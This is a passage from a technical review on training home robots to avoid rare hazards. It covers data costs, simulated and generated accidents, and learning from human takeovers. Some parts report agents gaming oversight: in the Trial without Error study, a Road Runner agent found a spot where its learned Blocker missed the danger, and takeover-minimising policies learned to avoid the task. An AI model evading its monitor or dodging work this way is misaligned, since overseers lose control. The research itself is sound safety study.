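Preparing real recordings for training can cost more than making them. An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) said an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare.

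Running the robot is expensive too. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) cites a public filing that puts the real cost at about $51 an hour on a single shift. Breakage adds to that cost.

### What a useful example of a hazard costs

The cost of one usable, correctly labeled recording of the hazard is a better measure than the price per hour, because almost every hour contains no hazard. The estimates below combine the published prices with assumptions, including, again, that the hazard occurs once per 100,000 robot-hours.

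| Method | Main assumptions | Cost per example, for 1,000 | Cost per example, for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting with supervised robots | One operator at $40 an hour watches four robots; each robot costs $51 an hour to run | $1 million for supervision and $5.1 million for robots | The same |
| Searching a deployed fleet's logs | Customers pay for the robots; software saves one clip per 100 robot-hours and catches half of the real hazards; a reviewer at $40 an hour spends two minutes on each clip | $2,700 | $2,700 |
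| Staging the hazard with a mannequin and cold water | Two people at $40 an hour spend five minutes on each attempt; discards, supervision and processing as in Zhang and colleagues' estimate; one attempt in 100 causes $1,000 of damage | $27 | $27 |
| Simulating the hazard | $20,000 to model the child, pot and water; 100 staged trials to check the model; $0.80 per attempt, with a third usable | $25 | $5 |

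Staging and simulation cost about the same for 1,000 examples, and simulation is much cheaper for 10,000. This comparison depends heavily on the cost of building the simulator. If modelling the child and the water cost $200,000 in engineering, each simulated example would cost about $205 in a dataset of 1,000 and $23 in a dataset of 10,000. The 100 staged trials would check only the braking and the splashing, because checking the simulated child's movements would require recordings of real children.

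The hazard's rarity doesn't affect the cost of either method, but searching fleet logs costs less when the hazard is more common. If it occurred once per 1,000 robot-hours, a reviewer would watch about 20 clips to find each usable example, at a cost of $27 per example. The fleet of 1,000 robots would collect 1,000 examples in 250 days, and they would show real children and real kitchens. If the hazard occurred once per 100,000 robot-hours and the software still missed half of the events, collecting that many examples would take 68 years.

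## What can simulated and generated accidents teach a robot?

Simulated accidents are cheap and hurt nobody. What a policy learns from them depends on which events developers count as accidents and what they train the policy to do instead. In most experiments so far, developers penalise collisions, though in some they train the robot to refuse an instruction or recover from a mistake.

### Putting a price on violations

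Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, worked in a physics simulator. They took a policy that had learned household tasks by imitation and trained it further with constrained reinforcement learning. The policy maximises its expected reward $J_r$ while keeping its expected cost $J_c$ below a limit $b$:

$$\max_\theta \; J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq b.$$

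The cost $c$ is 1 at a step where the robot breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. Because the limit is hard to enforce directly, the method turns it into a price. The policy maximises $J_r - \lambda J_c$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one violation, and training keeps adjusting that price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha (J_c - b)\right).$$

The penalty per violation rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls once it is below. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.035 and the limit $b$ to 20% of the violations committed by a policy trained only for task success. On one task, that limit was about 2.3 violations per run, so at 12 violations per run, each update would add about 0.34 to the penalty. If cutting past the child saves the robot with the pot some time, the shortcut scores higher at first, but the penalty keeps rising until the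 detour scores higher.

Developers have to guess how large a fixed penalty should be. When Zhang and colleagues tried one on their hardest task, success fell from 60.5% to 45%, and the robot still committed more than twice as many violations as it did with the adjustable penalty.

The robot also has to get into trouble during training, or it has nothing to learn from. The team drew on 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 object models, and wrote rules for five kinds of trouble:

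- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a narrow corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but that has left its view
- damaging fragile objects near the one it is handling
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a stovetop that is on

The program finds precariously placed objects by giving each object a tiny push and recording which ones move. A policy trained in one-room homes without these features committed 5.0 violations per run instead of 1.9 when looking for an object, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%.

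The table compares the full method with FLaRe, which trains the same starting policy for task success alone. A robot that stays pressed against a wall commits a new violation at every step.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Violations per run, FLaRe | Violations per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
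| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total violations across the tasks fell by 83.58%. The reported 3.85% gain in task success is relative and amounts to about three percentage points. The policy also stayed fairly safe on deliberately impossible tasks, averaging 2.2 violations per run, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

Nearly all of the improvement came from bumping into fewer things. Corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's violations. Contact with dangerous equipment was slightly more common under SafeVLA, at 0.065 per run against 0.02. Both numbers are so small that the difference could be chance, but these results don't show that the safety penalty taught the robot to stay away from a hot stove. FLaRe had already cut such contacts from 0.218 per run to 0.02 without any safety penalty.

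None of the five rules covers people or liquids, and the rule about stovetops would penalize a robot for touching the stove while lifting a pot off it. The simulated robot also moves its base in 20-centimetre steps, so it can't learn to brake gently.

Zhang and colleagues ran the trained policy on a physical two-armed robot in a pick-up task. Another model first converted the camera images into object positions, so the policy didn't have to interpret real images. They report that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They published videos but no success rate or violation count, and they say extensive physical testing is a necessary next step.

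### A limit on the average

The constraint applies to expected cost, so it permits rare disasters. Scalding a child once in 1,000 trips adds only 0.001 to a policy's expected cost, because every violation counts as 1 and a scald counts the same as scraping a wall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments need costs weighted by severity, but weighting alone may not be enough. If a scald counted as 1,000 violations, the scalds would add 1 to the policy's expected cost, which still fits under a limit of 2.3.

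*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft aim, because nothing enforces a boundary once the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (2026) adds that such training often leaves some violations in place or makes the policy overcautious. It instead trains a network to estimate the region from which the robot can still stay safe. The policy learns to pursue the task inside that region and to move back toward safety when it nears the edge. Across five benchmarks, this method cut the safety cost by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

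*SafeDojo* (2026) allows a direct comparison between a soft aim and a hard boundary. It keeps the adjustable price but moves the practice into a world model, a tool that self-driving companies such as Waymo and Tesla also use. Training works as follows:

1. From one starting image, the VLA proposes 16 different sequences of actions.
2. The world model predicts the video that each sequence would produce, eight steps at a time.
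3. One network scores progress on the task from the predicted frames. Another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step, using the current predicted scene and the planned movement.
4. Training makes a sequence more likely if it scores better than the other 15, after subtracting the price of its predicted collisions.

The developers trained the world model and the collision estimator on 1,500 simulated runs for each set of four tasks, half of which contained a collision. On tasks with an obstacle near the target, the policy finished without a collision in 53.25% of runs, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA's method. When the obstacle was in a new position along the path, the two rates were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

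The comparison included VLSA's hard boundary, a filter that adjusts each action to keep the arm away from obstacles. On average across the 16 tasks with an obstacle near the target, 82% of runs with the filter were free of collisions, compared with 73% for SafeDojo. But the robot with the filter finished only 32% of its tasks, while SafeDojo's finished 65%. I expect many parents would choose the filter for a pot of hot water, but it needs the scene's geometry as input, and the obstacles in these tests didn't move.

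SafeDojo also has better evidence from physical robots than SafeVLA. On real robot arms that had to move objects past a box, it completed 70% of 50 trials without touching the box, compared with 36% for SafeVLA's method. All the collision examples came from simulation, and the real data contained only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. So simulated collisions can teach a real arm to avoid a box, at least on five tabletop tasks with ten trials each.

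### Editing danger into real scenes

A box is easy to simulate, but a knife next to someone's hand is dangerous because of what the objects are. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboShackles*, made such scenes by editing frames from the DROID demonstrations. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. A vision-language model describes a DROID video and writes an instruction for editing its first frame. To create direct harm, it might replace the mug that the robot picks up with a knife, and the place where the mug ends up with a human hand. To create indirect harm, it might fill a pot on a gas stove almost to the brim with oil.
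2. An image model makes the edit and leaves the rest of the scene alone.
3. The vision-language model looks at the edited image and writes a description of the accident.
4. A video model turns the image and the description into a clip, and people discard clips with serious flaws.

This produced 7,200 hazardous clips. Yin and colleagues kept 1,200 for testing, with instructions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili, and paired the other 6,000 with 6,000 ordinary DROID demonstrations for training. They then fine-tuned a policy called World Guidance (WoG) to output the recorded action on safe clips and no movement on hazardous ones.

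WoG predicts a compact summary of the future to guide its actions. Training penalised the policy whenever this prediction was too similar to the hazardous future in the generated video (a cosine similarity above 0.2). Only this penalty used the generated accidents themselves, since the target action was always to stay still.

The unsafe action rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67% after training. The remaining rate was lowest for scenes with a hand (0.5%) and highest for objects that might fall (18.0%). It was 14.0% for fire scenes, which include the pots of oil.

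The test counts almost any movement as unsafe, so the starting figure is less alarming than it sounds. A response passes only if every predicted value for the arm's motion stays below 0.01. Even a robot that backed away from the hand would fail. Ten of the thirteen policies tested scored 100%, which mostly shows that nobody had taught them to refuse.

A more basic problem is that the policy could partly have learned to freeze when it sees signs of editing, since every hazardous training image was edited and every safe one was an original. The test can't rule this out because it contains only edited hazards. Adding images with harmless edits, such as a spoon in place of the mug, would help show whether the policy is responding to the hazard or to the editing.

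Ordinary performance fell somewhat. In one set of simulated tasks, average success dropped from 73.7% to 64.1%, and in another from 46.9% to 43.8%. (An appendix gives slightly different figures, with the second average rising to 49.0%.) Some individual tasks changed more. Success at picking up a Coke can fell from 92.7% to 74.7%, while success with drawers rose from 50.9% to 63.0%.

### Is doing nothing safe with hot water?

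If the pot is still on the counter when a child runs in, refusing to pick it up is a good answer. Once the robot is carrying the pot, "no action" could mean several things, some of them dangerous.

Suppose the robot is moving at half a metre per second. While it brakes with deceleration $a$, the water surface tilts, and in a pot of radius $R$ the water at the front rim rises by roughly

$$h = \frac{aR}{g},$$

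where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pot 24 centimetres wide, stopping in a quarter of a second raises the water by about 2.4 centimetres, and sloshing can briefly take it higher. Stopping over a full second raises it by only 0.6 centimetres, but the robot travels 25 centimetres in that time instead of 6. The better choice depends on how full the pot is and how far away the child is. A label that says only "don't move" gives the policy no way to learn this.

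The robot is still holding a pot of hot water after it stops. A toddler can walk into the robot or reach up for the handle, so the robot needs to move to put the pot down out of reach. RoboShackles would count this movement as unsafe.

Yin and colleagues found that DROID's data format could turn a refusal into a command to open the gripper, so they added special handling to prevent this during training. But their test ignores the gripper, so a robot that held its arm still and dropped the pot would pass. The test also runs offline, checking the movements that a policy predicts from a single image without a robot carrying them out. The researchers leave it to future work to collect actions that resolve a hazard safely.

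In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) treat a motionless arm as a failure in itself. They take a successful run in a physics simulator and spoil one stage of it by shifting the arm, rotating it or leaving it stuck. If the task then fails, their program proposes a corrective movement, replays the run with it, and keeps the example only if the robot now succeeds. This gave them 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for three tasks with cubes.

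They used the pairs to train an assistant that checks on a VLA every ten steps and takes over briefly if something is going wrong. It raised the average success rates of three VLAs by 4.0, 8.0 and 22.6 percentage points, and the weakest one improved the most. All reported tests were in simulation.

A pot-carrying robot needs this sort of data, which pairs each failure with a corrective movement that the simulator has checked. But FailSafe checks only whether the task succeeds, so developers would have to add a safety check, for example that no water spills and the pot stays a set distance from the child.

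### Moving recorded failures into new scenes

FailSafe's failures are random disturbances, which may not resemble the mistakes robots make. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) starts from recorded mistakes instead. The NVIDIA researchers wanted a system that could spot failures on video while a two-armed robot handled reels of electronic components.

The researchers first adapted a world model to 66 real recordings, 29 of which contained a failure. They then took the robot's motion from a failed recording, the donor, and inserted it into a successful one, the host. The world model generated about three seconds of video from the host's first image and the altered motion. If the robot in the donor recording had let go of its reel too early, the new video might show a reel of another colour falling onto a different part of the table.

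The same motion can end differently in a new scene, so Santhosh and colleagues labelled each clip by what it showed. From 108 attempts they kept 75 clips of failures, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one.

| Training data for the detector | Failures detected | Failure-free recordings with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 66 real recordings | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| The same, plus 75 generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

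The reduction in false alarms is as useful as the extra detections, because false alarms make a robot overcautious. Still, the comparison is based on five additional failures from one recording session. The team also corrected some of the test labels after looking at false positives, although it scored every detector on the same final labels. In a follow-up with two other detectors and three tasks, the generated clips improved results for five of the six detector-task combinations and left one unchanged.

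The detector learned to recognise missed grasps, slips and drops, but no policy learned to avoid them. For the kitchen, developers could record a robot spilling cold water a few dozen times, then generate the same spill in many other rooms. The method can't generate a type of failure that no robot has had. It also transfers only the robot's motion, so if a child caused a spill by pulling on the arm, the generated versions would leave out the child's part in it.

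### World models that expect success

All of this assumes that a world model will show a failure when the robot takes an action that should fail. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *MiraBench*. They suspected that world models learn to predict success because robot datasets contain so few failures. A model trained on thousands of examples of cups reaching the table may predict that the next cup will get there too, whatever the gripper does.

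They call this optimism bias, and define it as the probability that the model predicts success for an action that should fail:

$$\text{OB} = P(\text{model shows success} \mid \text{action should fail}).$$

To measure it, they altered successful actions in six ways: gripping too weakly, letting go early, letting the object slip while carrying it, making unsteady contact, tilting the wrist and overshooting the target. They gave each world model the same starting image with the altered action. They then used other models, which they had checked against human judgements, to assess whether the resulting video still showed success.

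The table gives eight of the twelve configurations, with scores out of 100. "Failures preserved" is the share of failing actions that the model showed as failing, or $1 - \text{OB}$. "2B" and "14B" mean 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, and "GR1" marks versions trained further on successful runs of a humanoid robot.

| World model | Ordinary tasks completed | Follows simple physical rules | Failures preserved |
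|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 14.0 | 7.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | 92.0 | 25.5 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B | 18.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | 92.0 | 22.7 | 12.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0 | 14.6 | 35.9 |
| Happy Horse | 96.0 | 12.7 | 56.4 |
| WAN 2.2 5B | 92.0 | 10.6 | 56.4 |
| WAN 2.1 14B | 58.0 | 18.1 | 87.2 |

Further training on successes made the smaller DreamDojo far better at ordinary tasks, but it showed failure in only 23.1% of the cases where it should have, down from 48.7%. The larger DreamDojo did worse than the smaller one. WAN 2.1 scored best at preserving failures, but it completed only 58% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have shown some failures correctly only because it is bad at showing success. Eleven of the twelve scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests only about 39 test cases per model, so small differences mean little.

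For safety training, this bias is worse than random error because it is always in the same direction. If the robot tries tilting its wrist while holding the pot and the world model wrongly predicts that the water will stay in, training will reward the tilt. The policy will learn to exploit such errors by taking unsafe actions that the model predicts are safe.

Yang and colleagues suggest training world models on more failures, and both SafeDojo and FailureGen do so. SafeDojo has some further protection because its collision estimator uses the planned movement and doesn't depend on the predicted video showing a crash. Given one step with a collision and one without, the estimator rated the collision as riskier 91% to 97% of the time, but these collisions involved the same kinds of obstacle it had trained on.

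### Where simulated accidents differ from real ones

Contact is the easiest part of an accident to simulate, but even contact labels are crude. SafeDojo's labels record only whether the robot touched the obstacle, so brushing a sleeve and striking a face would count the same. A physics simulator can also compute the force of the contact, which developers could use as the cost. A world model that predicts only video doesn't output force.

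Liquids are harder, and none of these studies measured whether spilled water went where real water would go. MiraBench's physical-rule scores cover solid objects that fall, slide or bounce, and they are low, with a maximum of 25.5 out of 100. In RoboShackles, a written description determines the accident before the video model generates it. A clip of boiling oil running over a stove can help a policy recognise that kind of scene, but it doesn't show how far or how quickly real oil would spread.

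Someone also has to define what counts as harm. To check whether their five rules had missed anything, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for other unsafe behaviour in the simulated runs. It proposed five new rules, including ones about wall collisions and falling objects, and the SafeVLA policy broke them far less often than FLaRe did. However, the original rules already covered between 95% and 100% of the same events, so this barely tested the policy on new hazards. GPT-4 could also find only hazards that the simulator contained, so it couldn't notice a scald in a simulation without hot water.

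Human reactions are the largest gap. In SafeVLA, FailSafe and SafeDojo, the robot works around furniture, cubes and boxes, but no people. RoboShackles adds people, but they do whatever the description says. Developers could program a simulated child to walk around the kitchen, but the policy would then adapt to that child's habits. If the simulated child always stood still when the robot stopped, the policy would learn that stopping is enough to keep a child safe.

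## How does a human takeover become a training label?

Takeovers happen in real operation, so any children in the recordings move as real children do. Each takeover also reflects a person's judgement that the robot should not carry on.

Suppose a remote operator is watching the home robot carry the pot of hot water when the child gets up and walks towards it. The robot keeps going for two seconds. The operator then takes control, stops the arm, spends five seconds steering it to the back of the counter, and hands control back. The log contains two seconds of robot actions that led the operator to take over, five seconds of the operator's own actions, and several minutes in which the operator watched without intervening. Learning algorithms differ mainly in which of these segments they use and what they use them for.

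In the formulas below, $s$ is the situation, $a_R$ is the robot's action, $a_H$ is the operator's action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

### Copying the correction

The oldest approach treats the operator's five seconds as one more demonstration. It grew out of DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which asks an expert what to do in the situations that a half-trained policy gets itself into. During DAgger's training runs, control switches at random between the expert and the policy. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this is risky, and that it confuses human drivers, who feel as if the steering lags. In their version, the human takes over on seeing danger and keeps control until the danger has passed. Training then copies only what the human did:

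$$L = -\sum_{\text{takeover}} \log \pi(a_H \mid s).$$

The policy would learn from the kitchen takeover to stop and steer away once the child is close. It would learn nothing from the two seconds before the takeover, so it might keep getting too close and then steering away.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars. On a real test car with virtual obstacles, their policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to be statistically meaningful.

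They also used the takeovers to set a danger threshold. Their policy was a group of networks, and they measured how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. They set the threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. Disagreement mostly reflects unfamiliarity, though, so networks trained on many examples of pots but none of scalds could agree with each other and be wrong.

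In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the robot's own actions stay in the training data. A policy trained only on corrections can change so much between rounds that it starts making new mistakes. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, draws equal numbers of operator actions and robot actions, and penalises the squared distance from each:

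$$L = \lVert \pi(s_H) - a_H \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi(s_R) - a_R \rVert^2.$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the single action that the policy outputs, and $s_H$ and $s_R$ are situations in which the operator and the robot, respectively, had control. If corrections make up a tenth of the data, each correction counts nine times as much as a robot action. On a simulated coffee-machine task, the success rate rose from 52.0% to 87.5%, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger and 64.9% for the same amount of ordinary demonstrations.

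The robot's half of the data still includes the two seconds in which it walked towards the child, and the policy goes on copying them. Sirius, the system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) present in *Robot Learning on the Job*, removes them. It sorts actions into four classes $c$ and weights each class by the share it should have, $P^*(c)$, divided by the share it does have, $P(c)$:

$$L = -\sum w(c)\,\log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

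Corrections get half of the total weight. The 15 actions before each takeover get none, because the operator took about two seconds to react, which is roughly 15 actions. Here is how that works out for a made-up dataset:

| Class of action | Share of the data | Share after weighting | Weight per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Operator's corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
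| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on a real arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. Runs with takeovers were also the most worth storing. On one simulated task, Liu and colleagues kept only 500 of more than 3,000 runs, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first, and the policy did at least as well as with all of them. But a weight of zero only removes the two seconds before the takeover from training, so the policy doesn't learn from them that walking towards the child was wrong.

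### Learning from the decision to step in

Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, does use those two seconds as evidence of something bad. It assumes that the operator has a limit in mind and steps in when the robot goes past it. The algorithm learns a cost $C(s,a)$ that should stay below a limit $B$ for actions the operator let pass and rise above it for actions that led to a takeover. In simplified form:

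$$L = \sum_{\text{let pass}} \max(0,\, C - B) \;+\; \sum_{\text{led to takeover}} \max(0,\, B - C).$$

Another term trains the policy to copy the operator's correction. Uneventful carrying therefore gets a low cost, the approach to the child gets a high one, and the detour becomes the action to imitate. This cost is much like the cost function in constrained reinforcement learning, except that the operator's behaviour defines it, so no engineer has to write a rule about children.

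The method requires developers to tune carefully how far back from a takeover the bad actions begin, according to *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025). Mandlekar and colleagues say it works only when the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions. Its test on a physical robot used a small racing car that had to get round a rectangular track without collisions.

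Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, reduced the idea to a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for the last action before a takeover} \\ 0 & \text{for every other action.} \end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning then carries the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount of 0.95 per action, an action 14 steps before the penalised one has a value of about −0.49 if it always leads to a takeover. The policy can therefore learn to give the child more room from the start. The data also include the operator's five seconds, but the method doesn't assume they were the best response. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

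In simulation, RLIF did well even with a clumsy overseer. When a robotic hand had to turn a pen, the overseer reached only about 40% of the best score, while RLIF reached 81% and HG-DAgger 60%. RLIF scored only 34% when the overseer stepped in at random moments, so the method depends on well-timed interventions. With a human operator and a real arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole and succeeded every time. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

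### Why a penalty may not be enough

Six years before RLIF, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues compared penalising dangerous actions with blocking them in three Atari games (*Trial without Error*, 2017). They defined certain events as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A human watched a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours, blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect, and substituted a safe one. The program also received a penalty for each blocked action.

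The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to predict the human's decisions. If $y$ is 1 when the human blocked an action and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the Blocker's estimated probability of a block, the loss is

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

They set a low threshold for blocking, accepting some false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe. The human then left, and the Blocker stayed on permanently.

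In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophes happened. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program that had been rewarded for seeking out the forbidden zone. Programs that received only the penalty kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the network repeatedly forgot to avoid the zone. Once it had learned to stay out, it got no new examples of entering, and later training overwrote what it had learned. A robot that rarely meets a child could forget in the same way.

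Road Runner went less well because the player could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The first Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, until the program found a spot in the top right corner where it could die without the Blocker detecting the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

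A single action at the last moment could prevent each of these catastrophes, but that isn't always possible with a moving pot of hot water.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how long the human has to watch:

$$\text{time} = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ the number of catastrophic examples needed. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 came to about four hours. If the program had already been fairly safe, with one catastrophic attempt per 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For a harder game, they estimated at least a year.

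Collecting enough cases would take far longer in the kitchen. If a child steps into the robot's path once per 100,000 robot-hours, as assumed earlier, an operator watching one robot would need 12 million hours to see 120 cases. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the program seek out catastrophes early in training, which is reasonable in a game or with a mannequin but not with a child.

### Avoiding takeovers without avoiding the job

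A robot can avoid takeovers by never picking up the pot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that methods that only minimise takeovers generally have this flaw. Unless the overseer objects to nearly every wrong action, many policies avoid takeovers equally well, and some are useless. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. When the overseer stopped it only for descending too fast near the ground, the spacecraft trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground.

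Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, and charges the new policy for departing from it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\right)\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability that an action triggers a takeover, $D$ measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\omega$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In the pot example, $\pi_0$ would be the policy that learned to carry the pot from demonstrations. Takeovers would change the robot's route near children, while the second term would keep it delivering the water.

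With a broader takeover rule in Lunar Lander, RIFT succeeded in 99% of landings and RLIF in 62%. RIFT's success rate stayed at 99% when the overseer reacted late. When the rule triggered takeovers even at normal landing speeds, RIFT learned to approach more slowly than the expert or the original policy. This is encouraging for safety because nobody had demonstrated the slower approach. But the overseer was software throughout, and the policy learned to avoid only what triggered a takeover. Under a rule that covered only horizontal movement, some of RIFT's landers crashed into the ground. Similarly, a robot whose operator watches for collisions but ignores sloshing water would not learn to prevent the sloshing.

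Peng and colleagues have tested takeover learning on physical robots among people. Their method, PVP4Real, trains a value network $Q$. While the operator is in control, the software keeps computing what the robot would have done, and training gives the operator's action a value near +1 and the robot's a value near −1:

$$L = (Q(s,a_H) - 1)^2 + (Q(s,a_R) + 1)^2.$$

A second term spreads these values to earlier moments, including those when nobody stepped in. The policy then chooses high-value actions while also copying the operator. In the kitchen example, the robot's proposed action, to keep walking, would receive the −1 during the five seconds of steering, and the second term would spread some of that negative value to the approach.

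The researchers trained a delivery robot from scratch in a corridor, with about seven minutes of human supervision. In one test, a person stepped in front of the robot and left after two seconds, and the robot had to stop at once and then move on. It succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 12 of 20 for a policy that imitated a similar amount of human driving. In another test, it got past a walking person in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 9 of 20 for the imitation policy. The imitation policy also made unnecessary emergency stops, so learning from takeovers seems to have reduced overcaution as well as collisions.

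### Takeovers in larger policies

RECAP, the laundry-folding system mentioned earlier, brings takeovers into VLA training. Physical Intelligence (2025) used it to train its $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ model. As *ExToken* (2026) explains, RECAP first trains a value function and uses it to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected. It then trains the policy to reproduce the actions both with and without that mark, $I$:

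$$L = -\log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid I, s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the marked version counts. In use, the policy favours actions that go with a "better" mark. Bad actions can therefore stay in the data without becoming the robot's default behaviour.

In the kitchen, the detour should score well. But hurrying past the child could also score well unless spills and near misses lower the score.

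*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes a newer method, FlowPRO, that doesn't need a value function. FlowPRO is part of a system called HyVLA-0.5 and learns from pairs of failed and corrective movements. The walk towards the child and the operator's detour would make such a pair, and nobody would have to define a reward.

Software is starting to do the operator's job. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a learned scheduler chooses between the policy, a return to a demonstrated path, and a programmed routine. On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, it averaged 89.67% success with a human intervention rate of 0.77%. HIL-SERL, in which an operator supplies the corrections, reached 83.67% with a rate of 54.03%. Because the person is there as a safety backstop, the remaining takeovers may be better evidence of danger than earlier ones were, but there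 would be far fewer of them to learn from.

### What the experiments count

Most of these methods have shown that takeovers help robots finish tasks. Far fewer experiments measured whether anything dangerous happened.

| Method | Tested on | Human input | What the tests counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without Error | Three Atari games | About 4.5 hours of watching | Catastrophes and game scores |
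| HG-DAgger | Simulated and real car | 10,000 recorded actions, then up to 2,000 in each of five rounds | Collisions and road departures |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Two simulated arm tasks | 30 demonstrations per operator, then three rounds of corrections | Task success |
| Sirius | Two simulated and two real arm tasks | Demonstrations, then three rounds of corrections by one operator per task | Task success and operator workload |
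| RLIF | Simulated tasks and two real arm tasks | Six or seven rounds of takeovers on the real arm | Task success |
| PVP4Real | Simulated driving and two mobile robots | About seven minutes per real task | Task success, with collisions counted as failures |
| RIFT | Simulated control tasks | None, since software played the overseer | Task success, reward and takeover rate |
| RECAP | Laundry, boxes and espresso | Demonstrations and live corrections | Throughput and task failures |
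| UniIntervene++ | Five real arm tasks | Demonstrations and occasional takeovers | Task success and human intervention rate |

HG-DAgger and Trial without Error measure harm, or a stand-in for it, most clearly, but HG-DAgger used virtual obstacles and Trial without Error used video games. PVP4Real's tests are the closest to the example of the child in the kitchen. However, its real-robot success rates count both collisions and getting stuck as failures, so a policy that bumped into people could score the same as one that froze.

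RLIF assigns −1 when an operator steps in because a peg is slightly crooked, and it would assign the same −1 if the operator stepped in because hot water was heading towards a child. Saunders and colleagues suggested recording an explanation of what made an action catastrophic. Even having the operator press a button to mark each takeover as "danger" or "task problem" would help, because developers could then train a separate cost function on the dangerous cases and leave the rest to the task reward. The label would still depend on the operator noticing the danger in time.

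## How trustworthy are takeovers as judgements of danger?

A takeover works as a danger label only if the operator stepped in because of danger, did so promptly, and was right that letting the robot continue would have caused harm. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, and each failure needs a different remedy.

### People take over for many reasons

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people step in. Eight people, all of whom knew how to steer robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, in 24 runs with about 2,000 attempts. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how close the robot was to finishing at every moment.

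The robot's individual actions looked about equally good whether or not someone was about to take over. People mostly took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the takeovers in data the researchers had set aside, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad individual actions. Still, only 17.5% of the moments the progress rule flagged were takeovers, so much of the participants' timing remains unexplained.

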